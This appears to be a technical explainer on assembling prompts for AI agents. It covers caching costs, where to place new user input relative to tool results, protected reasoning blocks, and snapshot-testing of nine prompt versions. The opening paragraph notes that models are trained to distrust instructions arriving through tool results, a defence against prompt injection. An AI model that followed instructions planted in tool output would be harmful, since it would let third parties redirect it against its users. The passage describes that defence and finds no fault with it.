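Caching determines where in the input text can be added with little computation, but the best role for that text depends on the model. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may ignore a system message that comes directly after a tool result, because they learn in training to distrust instructions that arrive through tools. If the user types something while one of these models is working, Anthropic advises putting it in the user message that contains the tool result. Either message would be at the end of the input, so the difference in computation is negligible.

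The cheap method also leaves old instructions in the input alongside the new ones. An occasional rewrite may be worth the money when following an old rule would be dangerous. In the 50-call example, one rewrite at call 25 adds about 15 percent to the bill at standard prices.

Recent Claude models return their reasoning in protected blocks, which the harness sends back with later calls. Editing or deleting an earlier message also invalidates the blocks that follow, because they fail a check. Turn-scoped messages avoid this because the harness never edits or deletes them.

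If a 500-token status report is added at every call in the example, leaving all the copies visible would add about 92,500 token equivalents at the standard read price. Showing each copy only once would add about 25,000 and would also prevent old reports from contradicting the current one.

### Testing a prompt that varies

A team can review a static prompt by reading it, but when code assembles the prompt, a small change in the code can alter the text in ways that are hard to see from the code. Hermes's developers therefore generate nine versions of the prompt and its tools, covering different model families and settings such as Telegram and scheduled jobs, and store them with the code. An automatic test fails if a change alters any version without updating the stored copy, and a member of the core team has to approve the new text.

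The test fixes the clock, the operating system and other details that would normally vary, so that these copies are repeatable. The nine versions also leave out users' own files and settings, so they cover only a small part of what the model might read. A prompt with ten optional blocks has 1,024 combinations.

Checking the text also takes much less computation than checking the agent's behaviour. Renor found that outcomes vary between runs of the same task, so each version needs several runs. At 30 runs per version, a static prompt needs 30 runs and a prompt with nine versions needs 270.

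Failures are also harder to reproduce with an assembled prompt. In addition to the prompt version and history needed for a static prompt, a developer needs the rules, task state and assembly code as they were at that step. Saving the exact input for every call is simpler and lets the developer check whether a broken rule was missing from the prompt or was present but not followed. Even with the exact input, a rerun may not fail in the same way, because a model can respond differently to identical inputs.
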